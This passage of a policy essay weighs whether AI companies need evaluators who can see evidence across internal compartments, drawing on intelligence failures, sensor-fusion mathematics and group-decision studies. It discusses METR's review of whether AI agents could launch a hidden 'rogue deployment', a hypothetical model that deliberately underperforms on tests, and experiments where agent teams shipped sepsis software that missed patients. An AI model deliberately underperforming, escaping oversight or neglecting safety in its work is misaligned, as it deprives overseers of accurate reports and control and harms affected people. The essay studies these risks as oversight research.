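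Much of the paper's support comes from other industries, and some of those examples also weaken its argument. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes are a good argument against letting companies certify themselves. But Enron and Wirecard both had outside auditors who reviewed the whole company's accounts, and both still collapsed in scandal. The paper mentions these failures and blames auditors' dependence on a few large clients, which may give even an auditor who can see everything a reason not to look hard.

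The authors also have a stake in the idea. Fortune (2026) reported that Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for such audits. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that it mostly doesn't intend to be the auditor, although it plans some pilot audits. Several co-authors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would probably get more work if audits became standard.

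### METR's trial at four companies

METR said in its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) that it would assess the risk of losing control of AI for each company "as an entity" instead of for one model at a time. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report* covered February 16 to March 16, 2026, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

METR tested the companies' best internal models and could read the models' unedited written reasoning. The companies also answered questions about what the models could do and how fast AI was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company before the company chose which confidential facts to release. The companies had no right to approve the public report, though they saw a draft a week early. METR included a statement that nothing redacted was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

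In the report, METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. Capability tests provide evidence about means, studies of misbehavior provide evidence about motive, and security and monitoring provide evidence about opportunity. At most companies, different teams hold these three kinds of evidence, and no single kind would answer the question alone.

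METR concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment. They lacked the means to make one that could survive a determined effort by the company to find it and shut it down. METR expected such a resilient deployment to become more plausible within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), its broad evidence let it set a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. METR is judging its own work, but the claim is credible because a capability test alone couldn't show whether a company would notice a rogue agent. The trial is also good evidence that competing companies will accept this kind of review. It is weaker evidence that the review catches dangers that separate reviews miss, because showing that would require comparing the two. The trial covered whole companies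 but only one type of danger.

The METR staff member who ran the process acknowledged its limits in *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. METR had to plan its argument before sending its questions, and each question needed an obvious link to misalignment. It couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. A friend of the staff member compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints.

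That is a serious problem for finding distributed anomalies, because an evaluator can't ask about a connection that nobody suspects. The trial also created a new compartment. For months, only "a tiny silo at METR" could see and discuss all the evidence. When more colleagues joined the discussion, they raised many points the small group had not considered.

### Leaks between competitors

An evaluator who works with several AI companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and RAND's account of how techniques leak makes it more worrying, since a valuable idea may be short enough to convey in a single conversation. Even if a confidentiality agreement stops evaluators from repeating what they learned, they will still know it when they advise the next company.

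Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage the risk with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms. They also suggest limiting each evaluator's access to what their role requires and dividing duties among several people. These limits would protect secrets but also recreate compartments inside the evaluating team, so someone on the team would need permission to work across them.

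METR tries to control what its staff say as well as what they see. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a rule against using private information to comment on AI companies. Even a remark that no company is close to some ability could reveal confidential information. New staff practice answering awkward questions in mock conversations, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

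How much an evaluator needs to know depends on the job. To spot the badly guarded weights, a reviewer needs to know that the risk rating assumed working filters, a fact that reveals almost nothing about how the company trained the model. The detailed account of training that METR couldn't ask for might well help an open-ended search for unknown problems, but it is also what a rival would most like to have. METR itself accepted in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, that companies don't need to share everything, because transparency sometimes comes at the expense of security.

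### Scarce staff on both sides

Outside access takes time from the people who understand the company's systems, and there may be few of them. They have to set up secure access, answer questions and supervise the evaluators, sometimes just before a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms to shorten negotiations and a single liaison to coordinate the work. Neither would help much when only one busy engineer can answer an evaluator's question.

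Evaluators are short of staff too. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement describing METR, other independent groups and the companies' own safety teams as "woefully under-resourced" for the pace of AI development. Money has become less of an obstacle for METR, which announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but finding experienced evaluators takes longer than raising money.

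In a recent exercise, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. If a company had 20 systems that needed the same attention, testing them would take roughly 120 person-weeks, or about two and a half years for one person, plus the time to compare the results. A large AI company could easily pay for that, but it would have more trouble finding enough qualified people to finish before the systems changed.

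The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, recommends sharing the work among several organizations. This would help with the load, but it would also divide the evidence again. The letter partly deals with this by asking companies to let evaluators share how their conclusions differ. But if an anomaly is spread across the company, each evaluator could correctly report a minor oddity in a different place, and their conclusions might not conflict.

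### The company still sets the scope

Companies can also limit what a supposedly company-wide review covers. In METR's trial, any participant could leave without public notice before approving the use of its confidential information. Participants could remove or anonymize confidential details about themselves, and METR decided which removals were important enough to mention. METR admits that its need for good working relationships affected how it designed the trial and how hard it pushed back on redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither well supported nor very relevant.

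These concessions may have been necessary to get four competitors to take part. But they also gave each company some control over what METR saw, and a company with something alarming to hide would have had the most reason to leave.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors treat an unjustified refusal of access as a bad sign, as financial auditors may do. At AAL-3, someone other than the company would also have to pay the auditors. Both ideas would make it harder for a company to steer an audit, but they depend on the company accepting an auditor with those powers.

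The latest commitments leave open whether anyone must see the whole company. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. The published commitment is only to "hire an external auditor", which a company could arguably meet by hiring one to examine a single model.

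## The case that analysis and authority matter more than access

An auditor with access to every file in a company might still read a warning without recognizing it, or recognize it and have no power to delay a release. Some scholars of surprise attacks think most warnings fail in one of these ways. In the cases they study, somebody already had the warning or could have found it, and the failure came afterward.

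If analysis and authority matter more than access, an AI company that opened its files to more reviewers would raise the risk of leaks and gain little safety. It would do better to give its existing reviewers time to follow up odd results and the power to act on them.

### Signals and noise before Pearl Harbor

In the classic study, *Pearl Harbor*, Roberta Wohlstetter (1962) asked how the United States could have had so many warnings and still been so unprepared for Japan's attack on Hawaii in December 1941. American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes, and Washington could usually predict Japan's diplomatic moves.

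Her answer rests on a distinction between signals, which are evidence of the danger actually coming, and noise, which is everything arriving alongside them that is irrelevant or points somewhere else. Zarate and Sokolski (2009), in *Nuclear Heuristics*, quote her conclusion that officials had the relevant material but also "a plethora" of irrelevant material. Messages that now look like plain warnings were ambiguous in December 1941, and some didn't fit an attack on Hawaii at all. Officials also had good evidence for each of the wrong interpretations.

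A problem with letting one reviewer see everything is that wider access brings in noise as well as signals. In the hypothetical case of the model that underperforms on purpose, a reviewer with every security ticket, test score and transcript would have the four important facts, but also many thousands of ordinary records and nothing to distinguish the four from the rest.

Before Pearl Harbor, however, the signals were dispersed among agencies, and security rules kept some of them from people who could have used them. The attack is therefore not a clean example of a failure to understand available evidence. Wohlstetter's distinction explains why a person with all the evidence might still miss the danger, but it does not show that scattering the evidence does no harm.

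### Leaders who hear a warning and dismiss it

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that no reorganization can prevent intelligence failures. He reasoned that evidence is ambiguous, people are ambivalent about it, and reforms decay over time. He blamed leaders more than analysts, because leaders often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. He called intelligence failure "political and psychological more often than organizational," in a passage that Kitchens quotes in *Crisis and Intelligence*.

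One of his examples is the war that Egypt and Syria began against Israel in October 1973. Israeli commanders had thought an attack more likely that May than they did in October. The chief of staff, David Elazar, was wrong in May and lost credibility with the intelligence officers he had challenged. In October he was right but could no longer persuade his colleagues. More documents would probably not have helped him, because he needed people to believe him.

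Accurate warnings can look like mistakes. If analysts predict an attack and the enemy cancels because it has lost the element of surprise, the analysts seem to have raised a false alarm. Similarly, if a safety reviewer at an AI company delays a model until engineers fix a flaw, and nothing bad happens, colleagues may remember only the delay.

Betts also doubted the usual remedies, such as appointing a devil's advocate or merging agencies. He thought leaders had too little time for some and others would create new problems. Reviewers are short of time too. Betts says that even in a brief, junior job at the National Security Council, he could never read all the relevant analyses.

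Failures can be "inevitable", as Betts's title calls them, without their number being fixed. *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?* (Wirtz, 2024) describes a paradox in Betts's work, that failures keep happening even though accurate signals are always somewhere in the system before a major one. A company can accept both points and still try to fail less often. Betts later gave more weight to organization. His book *Enemies of Intelligence* counts gaps in coverage and careless procedure among the causes of failure, according to the CIA's review of the same title.

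### Posner's objection to hindsight

The 9/11 Commission concluded that nobody had been firmly in charge of pursuing leads before the attacks, and it recommended a national intelligence director to oversee the agencies. Richard Posner (2005), a federal judge, replied that the Commission had exaggerated the benefits of central control and neglected the scholarship on surprise attacks.

His main complaint was about hindsight. *U.S. Intelligence Organization and Policy*, a review of three of his books, sets out the reasoning. Any large collection of facts supports many interpretations, and the number grows with the collection. After an attack, the interpretation that would have predicted it seems obvious, but analysts may have had no practical way to identify it beforehand. An inquiry that works backward from the attack will nearly always find facts that someone could have connected.

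Posner compared a central intelligence chief to a central economic planner, who can't know enough or learn it quickly enough. Reports take time to move up a bureaucracy and lose detail on the way. A single organization also tends to settle on one opinion. People who go along with a mistaken consensus share the blame, but a dissenter who is wrong takes all of it.

Posner preferred several agencies examining the same information and reaching their own conclusions, with a coordinator to bring them together. An AI company that followed his advice would have several reviewers with overlapping access and no single integrator. His advice is therefore hard to cite in support of tighter compartments, since reviewers can't check one another's interpretations if each sees different evidence.

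### What wider access can cost

The 9/11 Commission partly blamed institutional resistance for the agencies' reluctance to share information. In Terrorism Monitor's *The 9/11 Commission Report*, a former CIA officer defended that reluctance, saying the real concern was the safety of sources. A report that describes a prime minister's private medical records might point to a single doctor. Terrorist cells are often small groups of friends or relatives, so a leaked detail can identify the informant almost immediately.

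The officer still thought the balance had to move toward sharing. The proposed solution was a sanitized summary with almost every report, like those the CIA already wrote for terrorist threats.

The officer also thought the main failure before 9/11 was in collecting intelligence and had little to do with who could read it. The CIA's spying branch had no spies inside al-Qaeda whose reports it could share. Similarly, in the underperformance case, nobody had renamed the test files and rerun the biology test, so the most useful evidence did not exist.

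### What the government knew before Flight 253

On December 25, 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a Nigerian, tried to blow up Northwest Airlines Flight 253 as it descended toward Detroit. His bomb caught fire instead of exploding, and the passengers survived. Al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula (AQAP), had organized the plot.

Five weeks before Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to bomb Northwest Airlines Flight 253, his father went to the American embassy in Abuja, worried that his son was under the influence of extremists and planned to travel to Yemen. Other agencies had fragments of information about AQAP's plans and about a man who, in hindsight, was probably Abdulmutallab. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) lists 14 points at which the system failed. A White House review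 (2010) covers much of the same material.

| Who | What they held or could search | Why they did not make the connection |
|---|---|---|
| State Department | The father's warning, and a record of the son's valid American visa | A misspelled name hid the visa, and the department relied on intelligence agencies to judge who was dangerous |
| A regional division of the CIA | Some reports related to Abdulmutallab | It did not search the other databases and had poor tools for doing so |
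| The CIA's Counterterrorism Center | A database that included the key reports | Staff ran only a limited name search, and analysts were concentrating on threats inside Yemen |
| Analysts at the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC), set up in 2004 to combine terrorism intelligence | All the relevant reports | Nobody had the task of following every AQAP threat to the United States |
| The NCTC's watchlisting office | The embassy's recommendation, and databases with further evidence | It processed what arrived and did no research of its own |
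| National Security Agency | Reports that partly identified him | Its policy was not to nominate people for the terrorist database on partial identification |
| An FBI analyst | Nothing beyond what her computer profile let her open | Someone had set up the profile wrongly, which blocked relevant reports in the FBI's own systems |

The White House concluded that information sharing had not contributed to the failure, because the relevant analysts could have read what they needed. Most of the evidence supports this. Of the 14 failures the committee identified, three mainly involve reports that people didn't receive or couldn't open, and a fourth partly does. The others mostly involve incomplete searches, rigid standards and attention directed elsewhere.

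The case also shows how a warning can fall below a threshold when each office considers only its own part. The embassy's cable alone did not meet the standard for watchlisting. It might have met the standard if someone had added the other reports, but the watchlisting office judged the cable more or less as it came. This closely resembles a distributed anomaly, except that several of the people involved could have looked up the missing parts.

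Authority was a separate problem. Embassy officials recommended putting Abdulmutallab on the No Fly List but could not do it themselves. The watchlisting analysts did not think the rules allowed them to give extra weight to such a recommendation. The State Department could have revoked his visa on its own authority, but it waited for the intelligence agencies to judge him a threat.

Senators Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr rejected the administration's view that this failure was different from 9/11. In additional views published with the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence report, the two committee members wrote that some of the same systemic errors had returned. Yet they agreed that both the CIA and the NCTC had access to all the relevant reporting. They mainly objected that no agency had accepted responsibility for following every threat. The NCTC had told the committee that no single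 body was fully responsible for linking related intelligence.

Overlapping review, Posner's preferred safeguard, works only if the reviewers look for different things. It failed here too, since two agencies examined the same information and both missed the plot. Suppose each agency misses one plot in five. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one plot in 25. But if both are watching for attacks in Yemen when the target is Detroit, they will tend to miss the same plots, and the second agency will add little.

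Part of the failure is clear only in hindsight. Officials told the committee that the key reports had been among thousands of others, and that other threats had seemed more urgent. But by November 18 the embassy had the man's name from his father, and a thorough search for it would have been sensible even if nobody suspected a bomb.

The inquiries did not settle whether agencies should share more. A separate panel, chaired by former CIA deputy director John McLaughlin, disagreed with one of the committee's recommendations for wider access to counterterrorism information, but the committee stood by its recommendation.

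### Warnings before October 7, 2023

Hamas-led attackers killed nearly 1,200 people in Israel on October 7, 2023 and took 251 hostages. In February 2025 the Israeli military released the main findings of its own inquiries. It blamed a long-standing "fundamental misunderstanding" of Hamas, according to NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025).

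The most important warning was "Jericho Wall", the Israeli name for a Hamas plan to invade from Gaza. DW reports that Hamas considered carrying it out in May 2021, when Israeli military intelligence did not know about it. Senior officers knew about the plan by July 2022. Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* describes a classified General Staff meeting that month. At the meeting, Yaron Finkelman, then head of the Operations Division, ordered preparations for a war based on the plan, but the order led to no action.

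Finkelman commanded Israel's southern forces by the time of the attack. The investigative journalist Ronen Bergman reported that Finkelman had warned in 2022 that Hamas might disguise an invasion as an exercise. In a phone assessment at 3 a.m. on October 7, Finkelman apparently fell for the deception he had warned about.

Military intelligence also received at least ten warning signs in the two years before Hamas's attack and did not change its assumptions. Southern Command's worst-case scenario was an infiltration by about 70 fighters at two places, but about 5,000 crossed the border. More files might not have corrected an error of that size, because officers interpreted new evidence on the assumption that Hamas did not want a large war.

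Other warnings did not reach everyone who needed them. Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, first heard of Jericho Wall two weeks after the war began, even though he had earlier led both military intelligence and Southern Command. On the night before the attack, Shin Bet, the domestic security agency, sent information to military intelligence over WhatsApp, but nobody properly passed it up the chain of command.

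Later reviews were harsher about how the military handled the plan. All Israel News relayed reports that a panel under the retired general Sami Turgeman had found a "black hole" around the Jericho Wall document. The panel reviewed 25 inquiries, and the military released its findings in November 2025. Lappin's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness* reports that they included a "lack of engagement" with the plan among six main causes. According to Israel National News, the panel faulted the General Staff, the Intelligence Directorate, Southern Command and the Gaza Division, so the failure occurred at several levels.

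The account is still incomplete. In July 2026 another retired general, Roni Numa, was investigating why the security services had failed for years to recognize Hamas's plans. He partly blamed a reliance on technology, according to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026). Nearly all the evidence comes from the military's investigations of itself. Three years after the attack, Israel was still waiting for a state commission of inquiry (Helm, *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*, 2026). Without one, the record covers elected leaders less fully than officers. In *Questions Remain About Leadership Failures in the Aftermath of Oct. 7*, Ben-Zur (2026) asks whether the prime minister properly used his authority over intelligence.

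People with warnings also seem to remain reluctant to speak. *Israel is repeating failures that led to October 7, report warns* (Gordon and Rubinstein, 2026) describes a report by the October Council, a group campaigning for a state inquiry. The report cites soldiers, lookouts and security officials who said that personnel still feared raising warnings. Wider access to files would not reduce that fear.

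### Why access still matters

Supporters of whole-system visibility can accept most of this evidence and still reply that access is necessary, even when it isn't enough. Halevi had ample authority, but he couldn't ask what anyone had done about Jericho Wall because he had never heard of it. The FBI analyst's problem was harder to notice, because if a computer system hides restricted reports completely, a search that finds nothing looks the same whether the report is off limits or doesn't exist.

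Flight 253 may also make access look less important than it is. The White House said that agencies had faced major barriers to sharing information before 9/11 and had largely overcome them in the following eight years. Once an organization has fixed most of its access problems, most of its remaining failures will have other causes. An AI company with strict compartments and no similar reforms could be closer to the government's situation in 2001 than in 2009.

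To tell the three views apart, an inquiry would need to establish who held the evidence, who could have searched it and who had the power to act.

| What an inquiry finds | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Reviewers had all they needed from sanitized summaries, or nobody outside a compartment had any use for its contents | Tighter compartments, since they hid nothing that mattered |
| Several people each held part of the warning, and none of them could open the other parts or knew they existed | Someone who can see the whole |
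| One team held every part, or could have found them with an ordinary search, and did not recognize the danger | Better analysis |
| Someone recognized the danger and told a person who could act, and that person did nothing | More authority for reviewers, or a duty on leaders to respond |

A real case can fit several rows. In the October 7 case, Jericho Wall fits the last row if the inquiry traces Finkelman's order, and the second row if it traces what Halevi knew.

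Restricted access can also hide problems with analysis and authority. If nobody could open all the files, an inquiry can't tell from the record whether a reviewer would have understood them. It could find out more by giving people who don't know what happened the complete evidence, mixed with the ordinary records that surrounded it at the time. If most of them missed the danger, opening the files earlier would probably not have been enough.

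## Whether joining weak signals reveals what separate reviewers miss

In the 1980s, radar engineers had a problem much like that of scattered warnings. Several stations might each pick up a faint echo that could be an aircraft or nothing, and sending all the raw data to one place was expensive. The engineers wanted to know how well a central station could detect aircraft if each radar sent it only a short message. The same mathematics applies to AI companies, though they want short messages to protect secrets.

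Chamberland and Veeravalli's *Wireless Sensors in Distributed Detection Applications* (2007) traces this field, decentralized detection, to Tenney and Sandell's *Detection with Distributed Sensors* (1981). Tenney and Sandell treated separate sensors as a team and asked how each should turn its observations into a decision. In *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* (1986), Chair and Varshney worked out the best way for a center to combine those decisions.

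Their rule uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a report is when something is wrong than when nothing is. If a reviewer flags 60% of bad cases and 6% of good ones, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 10. Silence has a ratio of about 0.43, because the reviewer stays silent on 40% of bad cases and 94% of good ones. The center starts with the odds that a case is bad, multiplies them by the ratio for each report, and acts if the result passes a threshold. More reliable reviewers count for more, so a flag from one who flags 60% of bad cases but only 1% of good ones would multiply the odds by 60.

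Multiplying in this way is correct only if the reviewers are independent. Within both the good cases and the bad cases, a flag from one reviewer must not make a flag from another more likely.

### Four reviewers and 10,000 runs

Suppose an AI company runs agents on 10,000 tasks, and 10 of those runs are bad. Four independent reviewers check every run, and each flags 60% of the bad runs and 6% of the good ones.

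If the company knows only that one reviewer flagged a run, the chance that the run is bad is about 1%, and most managers would reasonably ignore that flag. A second flag raises the chance to about 9%, a third to 50% and a fourth to 91%. The chance rises even though each reviewer still has only the same weak sign as before.

A lack of flags is also evidence. If one reviewer flags a run and the other three check it and find nothing, the chance that it is bad falls to about 0.08%, lower than before anyone looked. So a security engineer who closes a ticket about one odd event is usually right.

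The company has to choose how many flags should trigger an investigation:

| Rule | Bad runs caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Follow one reviewer and ignore the rest | 60% | About 600 |
| Any flag | 97% | About 2,190 |
| Two or more flags | 82% | About 199 |
| Three or more flags | 48% | About 8 |
| All four flags | 13% | Fewer than 1 |

Requiring two flags catches more bad runs than relying on one reviewer, with a third of the false alarms. About one in 25 investigations would find a real problem, compared with one in 100 for a single reviewer.

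Two reviewers would not be enough for this. If either flag triggered an investigation, false alarms would nearly double, and if the company required both, it would catch only 36% of bad runs. With three reviewers, the company could require two flags and catch 65%, with about 104 false alarms. *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems* (Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias, 1987) similarly showed that a center receiving only yes-or-no decisions can outperform its most reliable sensor once it has at least three sensors. If the sensors also send a few bits about the quality of each decision, the center does about as well as one that receives all the data.

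To apply the two-flag rule, the center needs only a yes or no from each reviewer for each run. It doesn't need the security tickets, the biology questions or the model's written reasoning. Someone will need access to some of that material to investigate a flagged run, but only for about 200 runs instead of 10,000.

However, joining weak signals requires reviewers to report things they would not act on alone. In the hypothetical case of the model that underperforms on purpose, the security engineer closed the ticket, so a center would have had no flag to count. Each reviewer in the example flags about 600 harmless runs, and many people would be embarrassed to be wrong that often.

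The result also depends on how rare bad runs are. If only one run in 10,000 were bad, four flags would mean a 50% chance of a bad run instead of 91%.

### When flags share an innocent cause

Real reviewers are rarely independent. Suppose a harmless software update garbles the records of 1% of the good runs, and all four reviewers flag every garbled run. They flag other good runs slightly less often, so each reviewer still flags 6% of good runs overall.

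With a glitch in one run out of 100, the two-flag rule still works fairly well, producing about 241 false alarms instead of 199. But the stricter rules get much worse. Requiring three flags produces about 105 false alarms instead of 8, and requiring all four produces about 100 instead of almost none. When all four reviewers flag a run, the chance that it is bad falls from 91% to about 1%, little more than when only one reviewer flags it.

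Reviewers can also share a blind spot and miss the same bad runs, much as two agencies examined the same information and both missed the Flight 253 plot. In the extreme case, the four reviewers always agree, so combining their flags catches 60% of bad runs with 600 false alarms, the same as one reviewer alone.

A center could correct for these links if it knew how strong they were. *Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* (1992) extends Chair and Varshney's rule to do this, but the center needs a measure of how every pair, trio and larger group of sensors tends to agree. Four reviewers would require 11 numbers for good runs and 11 for bad runs, and no company could estimate the second set reliably from 10 bad runs. Deciding what each sensor should report is also hard. Blum, in *Sensor Networking for Detection*, cites the engineer John Tsitsiklis's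 proof that finding the best rules for linked sensors is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method for all large cases.

A more practical remedy is to check whether the flags rest on separate evidence. Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, tested this with groups of language models in cases where several reports repeated the same misleading cue. Voting, repeated sampling and open debate all failed to correct the error because the models were reconsidering the same bad evidence. When software checked each report against the original record, a small model was 68 percentage points more accurate than a much larger model without the check.

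This check requires slightly more than a yes or no, because the center must know roughly what evidence each flag is based on. The four signs in the underperformance case came from different kinds of evidence, so they are less likely to share an innocent cause than four alerts from the same logging system.

### Groups that have the answer and miss it

Combining verdicts can also fail if each reviewer's evidence supports the wrong conclusion. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people judging a suspect. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the others don't. Each person therefore votes guilty, even though together they know three exonerating facts and only two incriminating ones.

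A center that counted their votes would confidently convict. Similarly, if the company in the underperformance case asked each reviewer whether the model was dangerous, all four would honestly say no. The company would do better to ask whether they had seen anything odd, or to have them share the facts.

Psychologists call it a hidden profile when a group has enough information to find the best answer, but each member's initial information favors a worse one. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked university students in groups of four to choose among three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points to four each for B and C. In some groups, every student read all the information. In the others, each student read all four of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, though the group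 had all eight good points between them.

Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83% chose A. Only 18% of the 38 groups with split information did so, even though the researchers had warned the students that their information might differ. Discussion often made things worse. In one version of the split, the share of students who preferred candidate B rose from 61% before discussion to 75% after it. The seven split groups that chose A all included at least two students who had favored A from the start.

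Part of the explanation is probability. Suppose each student has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all four know then has a 76% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. Stasser and Titus also argued that people mostly remember and mention facts that support the option they already prefer.

Later researchers found the same pattern many times. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 hidden-profile studies and found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when information was split. Larger groups usually talked for longer and spent more of the time on what everyone already knew. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes an experiment in which groups still chose the worse option most of the time, even though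 members had the same goals and were paid for good choices.

Sharing the missing facts may not be enough once people have formed an opinion. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people misleading partial information and then had them read a discussion that included all the facts. Very few found the right answer. *Beyond group level* estimates that almost half of groups would fail because their members had already formed opinions, even if they exchanged every relevant fact. A reviewer who has already approved a model may therefore be a poor judge of new evidence against it.

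### The same test with language models

Researchers have recently repeated these experiments with groups of AI agents, which are cheap to run many times and easy to control. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) built 65 hidden-profile tasks and tested 15 language models on them.

In one task, four agents choose where to send people in an emergency. All four know seven facts that make two towns look better than a hill. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't: the river is just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, or a fire has blocked the truck. An agent that knew only one of these four facts would not be alarmed, but together they make the routes to both towns look unsafe and leave the hill as the right choice.

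Across all the models, groups with split information chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents with complete information. On three of the tasks, human groups were also less accurate after discussion (38.5%) than with full information (60.4%). The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better, but among these, neither size nor skill at reasoning alone reliably predicted group performance.

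Li and colleagues then tried to find out where the groups went wrong, using 18 of the tasks and two of the models:

| What the agents did | Accuracy with GPT-4.1 | Accuracy with Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed freely | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Discussed while another agent summarized what they had disclosed | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Followed a short protocol for exchanging facts | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Disclosed everything at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

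The agents could reason well once they had the facts, so their main failure was in not sharing them. That supports the case for having someone who can see all the evidence. The protocol is more relevant to a compartmentalized company, because it did not require full disclosure. Over two rounds, each agent shared one or two facts that seemed relevant and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarized the strongest evidence and the remaining doubts before voting. But each agent had only a handful of facts, so two rounds could cover much of what mattered. A security team with thousands of tickets would have to choose far more carefully what to share.

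Adding a dissenter had mixed results, which fits Richard Betts's doubts about appointing devil's advocates. One contrary agent in a group of four raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on three tasks from 23% to 49% but reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 89% to 31%. Larger groups gained less from discussion, which improved accuracy by 35 points with three agents and by less than one point with seven, although Li and colleagues tested most group sizes on only a few tasks.

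Han measured how much of the evidence a group needs to combine. Each of 16 cards ruled out some of 12 possible answers, and software gathered what several agents reported from their cards into one table. Accuracy was 26% when the agents' cards covered about 36% of the decisive clues, 96% when they covered 76%, and 100% when they covered all of them. An integrator might therefore not need all the evidence, at least when each clue is clear and relevant. Han also found that a much larger model couldn't make up for missing clues by reasoning harder.

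Software can also help human groups share private facts, depending on its design. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), human groups worked with a language model as facilitator. Groups revealed more private facts when the model facilitated at the level of the group. When it facilitated at the level of individual members, groups repeated widely known facts about half as often but did not reveal significantly more private facts.

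### Who takes responsibility for the whole

Teams can also miss a danger even when every member could have found it. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of AI agents behaved less ethically than single agents across 12 tasks. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause.

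In the main experiment, agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the software to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. In some runs, one agent did all the work. In others, a manager agent split it among eight coding agents. They all worked in the same folders, so each coding agent could open the others' files.

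With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams of agents than for those built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. Team members were less likely to run the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it missed sick patients, and less likely to try to fix it when they did notice. Srinivasan and colleagues call this pattern diffusion of responsibility, and the three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the gap.

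The researchers tried having agents review one another's code, telling every agent that it was responsible for safety, and requiring agents to report concerns to the manager, but none of these worked reliably. A group chat helped some models. The most effective single change was to name one coding agent as safety lead, with responsibility for the whole program and permission to change any file. On average across the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught then rose by 26 percentage points, or by 32 when the manager also wrote a document setting out the safety requirements.

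This is fairly good evidence that authority matters more than access, since the ordinary coding agents already had access. But the safety lead could also inspect and change every part of the program, while a lead with the same job in a compartmentalized company would first need permission to cross compartments.

The result was less clear on a second task, in which agents built a news recommender and had to choose between avoiding misinformation and attracting views. There, a safety lead alone made almost no difference on average. The lead and the document together narrowed the gap but did not close it. Diffusion of responsibility also explained much less of the gap than in the first task.

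All the agents were Claude models, and another Claude model labeled their behavior after learning how each run had turned out. It had to support every label with a quotation, which limits hindsight bias. The experiment measured priorities as well as detection. A program can catch more sepsis cases by treating more people at greater cost, so some of the improvement came from a different tradeoff between catching cases and limiting cost.

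### How far the laboratory resembles a company

Hidden-profile experiments exaggerate the problem in one respect, because researchers arrange the facts so that everyone starts out favoring the wrong answer. At an AI company, the shared evidence will often support the right decision, and separate reviewers will then reach it without pooling their information.

In other respects the experiments are too easy. The students had 16 facts about each candidate and knew exactly what they had to decide. Reviewers at a company have many thousands of records, most of them irrelevant, and may not know that there is a question to answer. Roberta Wohlstetter's distinction between signals and noise hardly applies when almost every fact matters. Pooling is also easier for people who know one another, and strict compartments could make colleagues less familiar with each other. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale's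 *Group composition and decision making* found, in a murder-mystery experiment, that groups containing familiar members did better than groups of strangers when critical clues were split.

The four-reviewer calculation doesn't require reviewers to persuade each other, but it relies on rates that no company knows. A company could use its ordinary work to estimate how often reviewers flag good runs. Estimating how often they flag bad runs would be much harder, because the company has few confirmed examples, and those don't include the bad runs that every reviewer missed.

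## What inquiries found when parts of a warning sat in separate offices

On September 11, 2001, 19 members of al-Qaeda hijacked four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. In the two years before, several American government offices had each come across part of the plot while also receiving tens of thousands of reports about other threats. Because of those other reports, their problem was more like an AI company's than like a simple laboratory task.

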